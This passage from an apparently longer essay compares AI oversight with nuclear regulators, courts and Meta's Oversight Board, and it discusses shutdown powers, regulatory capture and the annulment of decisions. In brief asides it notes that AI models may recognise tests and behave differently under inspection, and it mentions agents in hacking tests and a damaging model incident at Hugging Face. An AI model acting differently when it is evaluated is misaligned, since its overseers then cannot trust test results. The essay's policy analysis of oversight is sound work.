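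## Nuclear safety regulators: the power to shut down

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors and can order any of them to shut down, a power no AI evaluator has. The NRC is probably the closest working example of an overseer that can inspect and pause, though its powers go further. Its record and that of its Japanese counterpart show several ways an overseer with this power can still fail.

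### Who runs the plant and who can stop it

The company that operates a reactor is primarily responsible for running it safely, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). The NRC writes the rules, issues licences, inspects plants and demands action when it sees a danger.

Congress created the NRC in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power since the 1950s. Critics thought an agency that wanted reactors built would be slow to find fault with them. Promotion went to a separate agency, now part of the Department of Energy, and the NRC opened in January 1975 with regulation as its only job.

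The NRC usually keeps two of its own staff, called resident inspectors, at each plant. They resemble the evaluators now working inside AI companies, except that the law requires a reactor's operator to let them in. The NRC normally moves them within seven years so that they don't become too close to the operator. Other inspectors visit to check, for example, that valves close and that the plant could withstand an earthquake. One NRC employee told Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*, that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find".

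Most safety shutdowns don't require an order. Each licence includes a list of technical limits, and an operator that breaks one must stop the reactor within a set time. For instance, if an operator finds coolant leaking through the metal that holds the reactor's pressure, it typically has six hours to shut the reactor down and 36 to cool it.

The NRC can also order a shutdown when a plant breaks the terms of its licence and poses an undue risk. It can make the order effective immediately, so the operator has to obey while contesting it. In March 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The company wrote its own plan for restarting the plant, and the NRC judged whether the plan was good enough. The company replaced managers, retrained its operators and restarted the first of the two reactors in 1989.

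### Making the regulator justify new demands

The NRC can demand changes to a plant it has already licensed, but a regulation called the backfit rule limits this power. NRC staff must normally show in a written analysis that a change would substantially increase public protection and that the benefit justifies the cost.

The NRC can require a repair regardless of cost if the operator is breaking an existing rule or the plant would otherwise lack "adequate protection". In 1987, a federal court struck down an earlier version of the rule on considering costs because it could have let the NRC weigh cost even when deciding what counts as adequate. When several repairs would work, the operator ordinarily chooses between them, so the NRC is setting a condition. But the NRC may also prescribe a particular repair, which amounts to rewriting.

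After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, NRC staff wanted filters fitted to 31 older American reactors to trap radioactive material if operators had to release steam. The benefits the staff could quantify didn't cover the cost, and the commissioners never required the filters. A backfit rule for AI would stop an overseer from adding demands at every review. But it would also make it hard to require protection against harms whose probability nobody can estimate, including some of the worst.

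### Nuclear overseers that cannot shut anything down

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons, but it can't close a site. If a country breaks its commitments, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board reported North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2006. North Korea went on to test a bomb, while Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015 after years of sanctions. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites.

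The IAEA has even less power over reactor safety. It publishes standards and sends reviewers to countries that invite them. Its founding statute also requires it to promote nuclear energy, so it combines promotion with safety work, as the United States did until Congress separated the two roles.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board monitors the sites where the US Department of Energy builds and dismantles nuclear weapons. Congress created it in 1988 to inspect the sites and make recommendations, but it cannot give orders. The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation and explain any rejection. If the board thinks a danger is imminent, it sends its recommendation to the president. This duty to reply is a small burden and could also apply to AI companies that receive an evaluator's findings.

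But even a body that only advises needs guaranteed access to information. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting what its staff had to share with the board, and at the end of 2019 Congress changed the law to strengthen the board's right to see that information.

### Davis-Besse: a shutdown that came late

In 2001, inspectors at a reactor in South Carolina found cracks in the nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. In August the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why waiting was safe. The inspection required a shutdown. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when the plant was already due to shut down for refuelling.

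The NRC had good reason to suspect a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. A leak would have broken the terms of the licence. But the NRC decided it could not use this ground without direct proof, which it could get only if the plant shut down for an inspection, a situation GAO calls a Catch-22.

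NRC staff therefore drafted an order on a different ground, that a hazardous condition might exist. According to a staff memo to the commissioners, the plant would have had to shut down by 31 December and could have restarted only after FirstEnergy showed "reasonable assurance" that the nozzles had no significant defects. The order would have put the burden of proof on the company, which was the only party able to inspect the nozzles.

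The commissioners received the draft order on 21 November. About a week later, the NRC asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day the company offered to run the reactor slightly cooler (598°F instead of 605°F), keep a designated worker ready to start emergency cooling, and shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted and dropped the order. One NRC official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing", and the worker turned out to have other duties.

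On 7 March 2002, with the plant shut down, FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Acid from leaking coolant had eaten through six inches of steel. A steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding back the coolant, which it was not designed to do, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The plant stayed shut for two years.

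The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman rejected this on behalf of the whole commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). He wrote that the expert staff had unanimously seen no significant safety concern in waiting, and that the nozzle cracks turned out to be about as bad as the staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to blame them for a hole they hadn't known about. GAO could not determine the motive because the NRC had kept so few records of how it decided.

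Meserve is right that the hole alone doesn't prove the decision was wrong. But NRC staff had wanted the shutdown to allow an inspection, and one purpose of an inspection is to find faults that nobody has predicted.

The NRC's own estimates were also a reason not to wait. It put the chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of coolant at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such a loss would damage the core at about 1 in 370. Together, these give a risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year, more than five times the added risk at which the NRC would normally refuse to change a licence. NRC officials answered that the extra risk lasted only seven weeks and that they had accepted greater risks at other plants. Yet the figure they calculated for those seven weeks was ten times the maximum in NRC guidance on relaxing a plant's technical limits. The estimate also left out corrosion,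 so the real risk was higher.

Much of the reassuring evidence came from FirstEnergy, which stood to gain from a delay. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and accepted responsibility for its employees' false statements to the NRC about the reactor's condition.

The NRC might have found the corrosion earlier. Resident inspectors had seen clogged air filters and acid deposits on the lid, but didn't realise how serious these were. The NRC also inspected Davis-Besse less because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. For years, France had required operators to remove the insulation and examine the nozzles at every refuelling. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, but the NRC disagreed.

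### Fukushima: a regulator that served the industry

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the power company TEPCO. The reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake hit. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and three cores melted after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

Japan's parliament appointed a commission of ten people from outside the government to investigate. It held 900 hours of hearings and found that the relationship between TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), amounted to "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Both NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cut off all its power,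 but NISA never made TEPCO act. In the 1990s, another safety body had asked the power companies to write the explanation of why they needn't prepare for a long power failure.

In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi might reach 15.7 metres, while the plant's defences assumed 5.7 metres. It told the regulator, NISA, about the higher figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. NISA's power to shut down the plant was no use because it hadn't pressed for the information and learned about the main danger so late.

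The companies also had reason to think that regulators would side with them. In 2000 an engineer told the government that inspection records at Fukushima had been falsified, and officials passed his name to TEPCO.

Japan abolished its nuclear regulator, NISA, in 2012 and replaced it with one outside the industry ministry. In 2024 the new regulator for the first time formally refused to let a reactor restart, because of a possible active fault beneath it. The United States has not yet made a similar separation for AI, since CAISI both tests models for the government and serves as the industry's main contact there.

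### The cost of stopping too much

In *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump blames the NRC for the shortage of new American reactors. He points out that companies completed 133 of the reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. He argues that the NRC charges applicants by the hour, guards against trivial amounts of radiation and ignores the pollution from the fuels that people burn instead of using nuclear power.

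Researchers disagree about how much of the cost of American reactors comes from regulation. The physicist Bernard Cohen claimed in 1990 that increasingly strict rules had quadrupled the cost. New rules are particularly expensive in the middle of construction, because builders have to redo work while interest on their loans accumulates. But *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the rise. Workers on recent plants were also up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

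The timing doesn't clearly show that the NRC caused the decline in reactor orders either. American power companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, the NRC's first year, as growth in electricity demand slowed. Regulation did add to costs, but it's hard to say how many reactors companies would have built under a more lenient NRC.

Stopping existing reactors can also cause deaths. After Fukushima, Japan's other reactors closed one by one for routine inspections, and the authorities did not let them restart. The country had no reactors running between May 2012 and August 2015, apart from two that operated for about a year. Power companies burned more fossil fuel, electricity prices rose, and people heated their homes less.

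*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that about 1,280 people died of cold as a result between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country was similar, the total was roughly 4,600. A Cato Institute summary of the research, published under the same title, compares these deaths with an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projected 130 from radiation, and concludes that ending nuclear production has probably killed more people than the accident did.

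This comparison has a serious weakness because it uses the deaths from the accident that had already happened, rather than any deaths the shutdowns prevented by avoiding another one. Nobody knows how many they prevented, and the number might be zero or very large. The national estimate also assumes that people elsewhere responded to higher prices as people in large cities did. And the government could have subsidised heating, so the deaths don't follow from the shutdowns alone.

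The economists later gave the paper a more modest title, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021). Its abstract still links higher electricity prices to deaths in very cold weather, but no longer compares those deaths with deaths from the accident. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that Japan's campaigns to save electricity after the accident increased deaths on very hot days.

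Deaths like these are easy to overlook because nobody can tell which individuals would otherwise have lived. An overseer that halted an AI system used in hospitals could cause deaths in the same way and never know. Japan's shutdowns also had no agreed end, because the old safety rules had lost all credibility and the new regulator didn't have its own ready until July 2013. For two years, power companies couldn't know what they had to do to restart.

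### Orders from the president

Trump's order of May 2025 criticises the NRC and requires it to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, and on keeping an old one running within a year. The NRC must also revise all its regulations, cut staff and set strict limits on when it may demand design changes during construction. Its mission now includes "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", which brings back some of the conflict that Congress tried to remove in 1974. Congress had already moved in this direction with a 2024 law, quoted in the order, that tells the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

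Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029, without giving a cause. The NRC's founding law allows a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2026 the Supreme Court gave the president more power over independent agencies, which critics fear he could use against the NRC (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). The White House budget office now also reviews the NRC's reactor safety rules before they take effect.

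The NRC has since changed how it inspects plants and who advises it:

- In February 2026 it announced that it would combine its licensing and inspection teams, to create "a single point of accountability", according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026).
- By March, officials had proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40%, and those for emergency preparedness by 56%. Resident inspectors would stay.
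- In October it finalised a rule that lets companies reuse safety data from reactors built for the energy and defence departments. The NRC says it will still review each application independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*.
- In November it published a rule narrowing the work of its expert safety committee. The committee would lose its right to recommend new regulations and get an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

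Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. The current chairman, Ho Nieh, disagrees. Acharya (2026) reports in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* that Nieh argues regulators must license reactors faster because demand for power is soaring. Some of that demand comes from AI data centres.

In *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*, Capito (2026) credits the NRC with its fastest ever renewal of this kind of reactor licence, at nearly half the time and cost that were normal two years earlier. Capito, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the agency, also welcomed its decision to reset its inspection programme. But Commissioner Bradley Crowell warned in EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*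 that the NRC is meeting its deadlines while handling roughly one application at a time. He has also said that many of its most experienced staff have left.

NRC officials say shorter inspections are justified because operators now perform well and inspectors find little. This is plausible, and the inspector who spoke to Nilsen doesn't expect the cuts to cause a major accident. But the NRC inspected Davis-Besse less, for much the same reason, while the acid was eating through the reactor's lid.

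It will also take a very long time to learn from accidents who is right. Suppose each of America's 95 or so reactors has a 1 in 20,000 chance of core damage every year, which is close to the official estimate for Davis-Besse. The chance of a decade without any core damage is then about 95%. If weaker oversight doubled the risk, the chance would still be about 91%, so a decade without core damage would be almost no evidence either way. Inspectors' findings, near misses and radiation doses would give earlier evidence, but fewer inspections would produce less of it.

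In September 2026 the senior Democrats on two congressional spending panels asked the NRC what would make it restore a requirement it had dropped. According to their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents were under revision.

### Where reactors and AI differ

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* lists nuclear power among the industries in which officials successfully supervise companies that know more than they do. Wills would give AI supervisors wide access to information and discretion over how to use it, including the power to delay releases and require changes to systems. He admits that companies could capture supervisors by offering them much higher salaries, and that the scope of supervision could grow.

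The comparison between nuclear and AI oversight is weakest where the NRC relies on physics. Engineers can measure a crack and calculate how fast it will grow. The NRC's estimate for Davis-Besse was wrong, but outside experts could check each number and explain the mistake. Nobody has a comparable method for calculating the chance that an AI model will cause a disaster, so an AI overseer would have to rely more on test results and on what systems have already done.

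Reactors also change slowly. The average American reactor is about 42 years old, and it was reasonable to give operators five months to inspect their nozzles. By contrast, the agents in OpenAI's hacking tests had a new message board running within about a day of a restart.

The NRC also benefits from the fact that reactors stay in one place. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a regulator could put inspectors at every one of these companies. But a company can copy a model to another country in hours, and a regulator can't use a shutdown order to recall published weights.

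A reactor also can't change its behaviour because it is being inspected. FirstEnergy could mislead the NRC about its nozzles, but an inspector's presence didn't change the nozzles. AI models may recognise tests and behave differently during them, so their inspectors have to worry about being misled by the model as well as by the company.

Stopping AI is in one respect easier than shutting down a reactor, which needs cooling long afterward, as Fukushima showed. A model that nobody is running does nothing, although someone could still steal it.

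In October 2026 a group of scientists published a letter asking for an international AI body. If governments modelled it on the IAEA, it would need something to measure. IAEA inspectors can weigh plutonium, and they treat eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Advanced computer chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but the same chips can train a more capable model each year as methods improve. Enforcement would be even harder. If the body could only report violations to the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto any action against their own companies.

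## Courts: setting a decision aside and sending it back

In 1987, a federal court struck down the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on demanding changes to existing reactors. The court left the commission to write a new rule, which it upheld in 1989. This power, called judicial review, is probably the most thoroughly tested example of a power to stop a decision without making it, and courts have used it long enough to show how it goes wrong.

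### Legality and merits

Suppose a health agency refuses to let hospitals use an AI system that reads X-rays, and the developer goes to court. In judicial review, the judges decide only whether the agency refused lawfully. They check whether the legislature gave it this power and whether it followed the required procedure, considered the evidence and explained its decision. They don't weigh the evidence themselves or rule on whether hospitals may use the system, as they would if they could decide the case on its merits. If the refusal was unlawful, the judges annul it and the agency has to make a new decision, which may well be another refusal.

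A court can send a case back to the agency and still, in effect, make the decision itself. If the judges' reasoning leaves the agency only one lawful decision, sending the case back is a formality. Judges can also set aside a conclusion they dislike by finding that no reasonable agency could have reached it.

### The Chenery case, step by step

The standard American example is the Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943), a dispute over shares in Federal Water Service, a holding company that owned water, gas and electricity businesses in thirteen states. A 1935 law required such companies to simplify their structures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, had to approve each reorganisation plan.

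Between November 1937 and June 1940, while the SEC considered one plan after another, Federal's managers bought 12,407 of its 159,269 preferred shares on the open market. The fourth plan would have converted preferred shares into ordinary shares in a new company, giving the managers more than 10% of it. In September 1941 the SEC approved an amended version of the plan that required the managers to surrender the shares they had bought, at cost plus 4% interest, while about 6,000 other holders could convert theirs.

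The managers complained to an appeals court, which set the order aside, and the SEC took the case to the Supreme Court.

The judges there worked from the record, meaning the evidence the SEC had collected and its findings. The record helped the managers because the SEC had found that they bought honestly, openly and at a fair price.

The SEC had said it was only applying principles that courts had already established. The Supreme Court read the cases and found no such principle, since courts generally let directors trade in their own company's shares. By then the SEC's lawyers had a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and that the SEC knew from experience how easily they could abuse this. Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion accepted that the SEC had broad powers to deal with such abuses. But the SEC had not relied on those powers in 1941, and the Court would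 judge an order only by the reasons the agency gave for it at the time. Judges who supplied a better reason would be making a policy choice that Congress had left to the SEC.

The Court therefore sent the case back without saying what the SEC should decide. Frankfurter (1943) had written to the Chief Justice a few days earlier that he had only hinted that a general rule against such purchases would have changed the case. He explained that the SEC might have read anything more explicit as an invitation to issue such a rule.

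The managers then asked for the same terms as everyone else, and in February 1945 the SEC refused. This time it relied on the 1935 law and its own experience. Managers draw up the plan and can amend it at any time, and their choices about dividends and accounts affect the share price, so they could profit by encouraging other people to sell cheaply. The SEC still didn't accuse these managers of doing so, but argued that it would be practically impossible to prove that such purchases had done no harm. In 1947 the US Supreme Court upheld the refusal, holding that the Court's job ends once an agency has acted on substantial evidence and within its legal powers.

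Justice Robert Jackson, joined by Frankfurter, thought this made judicial review "a hopeless formality". He objected that no law had forbidden the purchases and that the Court was deferring to the SEC's experience in "solving a problem with which it had never before been confronted".

Jackson was right that this was hard on the managers, who could not have known the rule they were breaking. But the first ruling made the SEC drop a false claim about the law and publicly commit to a reason that the next company could cite against it. An AI overseer that may not rewrite a company's decisions would have to accept similar results. If it halts a release because the company's evidence of safety is poor, the company may return with the same model and better evidence, and the overseer may have to allow the release.

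### Breaking a judgment in France

France has tried harder than most countries to stop its judges from making law. Ferrand, in *Les cas d'ouverture à cassation en droit français*, traces France's highest civil court to 1790, when revolutionaries who distrusted the old royal courts set up a tribunal to break (*casser*) unlawful judgments. The tribunal could annul a judgment that contradicted the text of the law, but only the legislature could interpret an unclear law.

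This arrangement could lead to deadlock, because a lower court could reach the same result again after an annulment, as the SEC did. After a second annulment, the question had to go to the legislature. France ended this compulsory referral in 1807, and from 1837 a second annulment in the same case bound the next court. The tribunal had begun with only the power to annul judgments, and it gained final authority on the law largely because someone had to settle these disputes.

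The Cour de cassation, as it has been known since 1804, still does not re-examine the facts of a case. Service-Public's *Challenging a civil or criminal judgment*, a government guide for litigants, explains that the court won't try to find out whether it was your neighbour's dog that bit you. It checks whether the lower court applied the right rule, followed the procedure and gave reasons. It can also annul only part of a judgment. In a dispute with a builder, for example, it could uphold the damages but cancel an order to resume the work.

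When a French judgment is annulled, the case normally goes to a different court, so one from Amiens might go to Douai. The SEC, by contrast, reconsidered its own decision. People who have to reconsider often just look for better reasons for what they already believe, so if an overseer sends a release decision back to an AI company, different people there should probably make the new decision, perhaps directors instead of product managers.

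The Cour de cassation can also settle a case itself when it only needs to apply the law to facts the lower court has established. According to Ferrand's figures, it did so in 3% of appeals in 2008, while 19% ended in an ordinary annulment.

A court that sends a case back with binding instructions also passes on its own mistakes. From 1971, a litigant could not appeal again if the second court had followed the Cour de cassation's ruling, even if the Cour had since changed its position (Cour de cassation, 2021). *Le préjudice d'anxiété, décor d'une « révolution » procédurale* (Adam, 2021) describes the case that ended this rule. A worker who wanted compensation for anxiety about his exposure to asbestos lost in 2018 because the second court followed the Cour's ruling. In April 2021 the full Cour let him appeal again, and he won.

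### Judges without force

In *Federalist 78* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, Alexander Hamilton argued that courts would be the least dangerous branch of government. The executive commands armed force and the legislature controls public money, while judges "can take no active resolution whatever" and need the executive's help to carry out their judgments.

Courts have other restraints too. They wait for someone to bring a case, so judges can't go looking for policies they dislike. They hear both sides and publish their reasons, which critics and higher courts can challenge. French law has made judgments without reasons void since 1810.

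Courts wait for someone to bring a case, which works poorly for AI. People can't sue unless they know who harmed them, and when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it did not know who was behind it. An AI overseer would need to open investigations on its own initiative, which makes it more important for the overseer to hear the company's side and explain its decisions.

### Interim stays

An order may do harm before a court decides whether it is lawful. Judges can sometimes grant a stay, which suspends the order until they have ruled. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the US Supreme Court considered when they may do so. Jean Marc Nken was fighting deportation to Cameroon and wanted to remain in the United States until a court had decided his case.

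Judges decide whether to grant a stay using a four-part test, which Blackman (2013) quotes. They ask whether the applicant has made a strong showing that he is likely to win, whether he will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure the other parties, and where the public interest lies. They cannot assume that the balance of hardship favours the applicant.

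Judge Richard Posner reduced a similar test to a formula in 1986. Let P be the chance that the applicant will win, A the harm to him if the court wrongly refuses to help, and B the harm to others if the court wrongly agrees. The court should help if

P × A > (1 − P) × B

Suppose a regulator has ordered an AI product offline, the company has a 30% chance of winning its case, and a wrongful shutdown would cost it $100 million that it could never recover. The court should let the product stay online only if wrongly leaving it online would cause less than about $43 million of harm. This calculation is less useful when the danger is a rare disaster, because nobody can reliably estimate the harm from leaving the product online, while the company's lawyers will have a precise figure for its losses from a shutdown.

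Judges also depend on what the parties tell them. In Nken's case, government lawyers assured the Supreme Court that the authorities helped people return if they won their cases after being deported. In 2012 the government admitted that this had not been reliably true.

### When judges become managers

Annulment works only if there is a decision to annul. In the 1970s, American judges found that entire state prison systems were so violent and filthy that they violated the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. There was no single decision to set aside and send back, so the judges ordered improvements. When states did little, the orders became more detailed. In 1976 Judge Frank Johnson ordered Alabama to provide at least one toilet for every 15 prisoners and one shower for every 20. Another federal judge ruled against Texas's prisons in 1980, and court supervision there lasted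 until 2002.

Judges took over schools in much the same way. In Kansas City, a judge trying to undo racial segregation approved plans that included a planetarium and a 25-acre farm, partly to attract white pupils from the suburbs. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that he could not raise local taxes but could order the school district to do so. In 1995 it ruled that he had exceeded his authority by ordering pay rises for nearly all the staff.

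States deserve some of the blame for this, not only judges who wanted power. In California, courts found that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six or seven days because of bad medical care, which the state had failed for years to fix. The order the Supreme Court upheld there in 2011 was better designed than Alabama's. It required the state to reduce its prison population to 137.5% of what the buildings were designed to hold, but let it choose how.

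An AI overseer could also gradually become a manager if a company kept failing to repair a system that people depended on. It would usually have less justification for this, because switching off a chatbot is much easier than closing a prison.

### Iran's Guardian Council

A body that formally only reviews decisions can still end up governing. Iran's Supreme Leader appoints six clerics to the Guardian Council, and parliament elects six lawyers from a list drawn up by the head of the judiciary, whom the Leader also appoints. The Council checks every bill against Islamic law and the constitution, and sends the ones it rejects back to parliament without formally amending them.

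But the Council doesn't wait for a complaint, and conflict with Islam is a broad enough ground to reject almost any bill. It also supervises elections. In 1991 it interpreted this as a power to approve or reject candidates, and because it has the final say on what the constitution means, nobody could overrule it. Before the parliamentary election of 2004 it disqualified more than 2,000 candidates, including about 80 sitting members. In 2021 it allowed seven of 592 applicants to run for president.

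Like the English king with his veto, the Council can influence even the bills it never rejects. It also helps decide who writes them, because it vets candidates. An AI overseer would have a similar power if it could veto who runs an AI company or its safety team. This would let it shape what systems say without changing them directly, though the veto might sound like a reasonable precaution.

### Packed, ignored, late and confused

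Governments can also defeat a court from outside. After the Law and Justice party won Poland's 2015 election, the new parliament chose judges for three seats on the constitutional court that the previous parliament had already lawfully filled. When the court ruled against the government in March 2016, the prime minister refused to publish the judgment in the official journal, a step required for it to take effect. Hamilton cited the courts' dependence on the executive to reassure readers, but that dependence is also the courts' main weakness.

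Delay does damage even when everyone obeys the court. In Chenery, almost six years passed between the SEC's first order about Federal's shares and the final ruling. Ferrand reports that the Cour de cassation cut the average time for a civil appeal from 587 days in 2000 to 368 in 2008, when 18,890 cases were still pending. ChatGPT has existed for about four years, so a dispute as long as Chenery would outlast several generations of models.

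Judges may also defer to experts because they can't follow the experts' reasoning. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying during deliberations over a 1984 air pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." For the next forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, but judges still have to deal with scientific questions.

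Caputo argues that courts have mostly checked procedure, such as whether the agency kept a record and gave reasons, and that these requirements have piled up. In one recent case, an agency needed three years and had to process 700,000 public comments to change one number, the limit on fine particles in the air.

Caputo proposes "deference to audit" for agencies that use AI. Judges would check that an agency had audited its AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to its general expertise. A single audit could support many decisions, which would save time. But a judge who can't follow a technical evaluation may also be unable to tell a good audit from a bad one. Audits can be very bad when the audited party chooses the auditor, as happened with the factories in Gujarat.

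### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched its Oversight Board in 2019. The Board is the nearest thing to a court in the technology industry. It hears appeals about whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up, and its ruling on that post binds the company. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta may refuse but must answer publicly. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust. It put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022.

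The Board's best-known ruling resembled Chenery. Facebook had suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The Board agreed that the company had grounds to suspend him, but found that its rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension. It gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty consistent with those rules, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension. Some critics complained that the Board had dodged the question, an impression that sending a decision back always gives to some degree.

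A recommendation can achieve much less than an order, as a 2023 case shows. Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta removed the video but declined the Board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months.

Yoshino and Lemos, both members of Meta's Oversight Board, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is the Board's own figure, and partial adoption could mean a lot or hardly anything. The Board also reviews only a tiny share of disputes. In 2022, users submitted about 1.3 million appeals and the Board published about a dozen decisions.

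A group of critics called the Real Facebook Oversight Board regards the official Board as cover for the company. The official Board cannot make binding decisions about the algorithms that determine which posts people see, and it relies on Meta for information. In 2021 it complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave politicians and celebrities special treatment. When Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end fact-checking in the United States, the Board could only criticise the change afterwards as hasty.

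Yoshino and Lemos admit that the Board is far from perfect, but they want AI companies to set up similar bodies because legislation is too slow to be enough by itself. They ask for irrevocable funding, published reasons, and members from around the world who serve fixed terms and cannot be removed without cause. They find that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust falls short of this standard. Directors chosen by the trust now hold a majority on the company's board, but the trust's governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders keep little-understood powers to override it.

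These demands are sensible and would make such a body harder to capture. But Yoshino and Lemos also want the new bodies to "take specific decisions", as the Board does with posts, and it's less clear what those decisions would be about.

### What would count as a case

A Facebook post is easy to rule on because a user wrote it, Meta decided what to do with it, and it stays the same while the Board deliberates. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own system, usually without anyone making a decision about it, and the same question may get a different answer tomorrow. A ruling on one answer would therefore help only one user, unless the company had to change the model to comply, which would amount to rewriting.

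There would also be far too many cases. If a model gave 100 million answers a day and one in a million was dangerous, there would be 36,500 dangerous answers a year. A body that decided 50 cases a year would review about one in 700 of them. The Oversight Board's charter tries to address this problem by asking Meta to apply a ruling to identical posts in a similar context, where feasible. Software can find copies of a photograph, but this approach would help less with a chatbot because two people rarely have identical conversations with one.

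A case could instead be about a pattern. A complainant might show that one version of a model gives the wrong dose of a certain medicine in 4% of tests, and both sides could check and dispute that figure. The limits that Kalkar and colleagues would put on evaluators' findings would also work for complaints. Under their proposal, a finding would state the model version, its use, who the users are, which decisions humans still make, and what the evaluator did not examine.

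The best candidate for annulment is probably a decision by people at the company, such as releasing this version, selling it to hospitals, or leaving it online after learning that the chatbot had given wrong doses. Such a decision has a date and an author, and the company can record the evidence and reasons behind it. An overseer could annul the decision and send it back to the company, which would have to decide again. The chatbot's bad answers would be evidence, but the overseer would not rule on what the chatbot should have said.

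Companies update their models so often that many cases would be about a version nobody uses any more. American courts have had a way to handle this kind of problem since 1911, when the Supreme Court agreed to decide an expired dispute because it was "capable of repetition, yet evading review".

An overseer would also need to know when an updated model counts as new and needs another decision. Caputo proposes a test for government agencies, under which a material change to an AI system counts as amending the rule the system applies and so requires a new legal process. "Material" will be hard to define, because one edited sentence in a system prompt can change more answers than weeks of retraining, and companies will have an incentive to call their updates minor.

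## Who can pause an AI system, and on what terms

Most of the people who can halt an AI system today work for the company that runs it. Some governments can also order a halt, but their powers are mostly new, untested or created for another purpose.

### Company committees and promises

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has an explicit power to stop releases, even those that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. It can also demand safety measures. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and its chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the plan after OpenAI made commitments, including some about the committee.

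On paper, the committee can therefore set conditions as well as pause a release. It's hard to tell how it uses these powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The strongest measure the agreements mention is halting a release, so they mention no way to stop a model that OpenAI never planned to release, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

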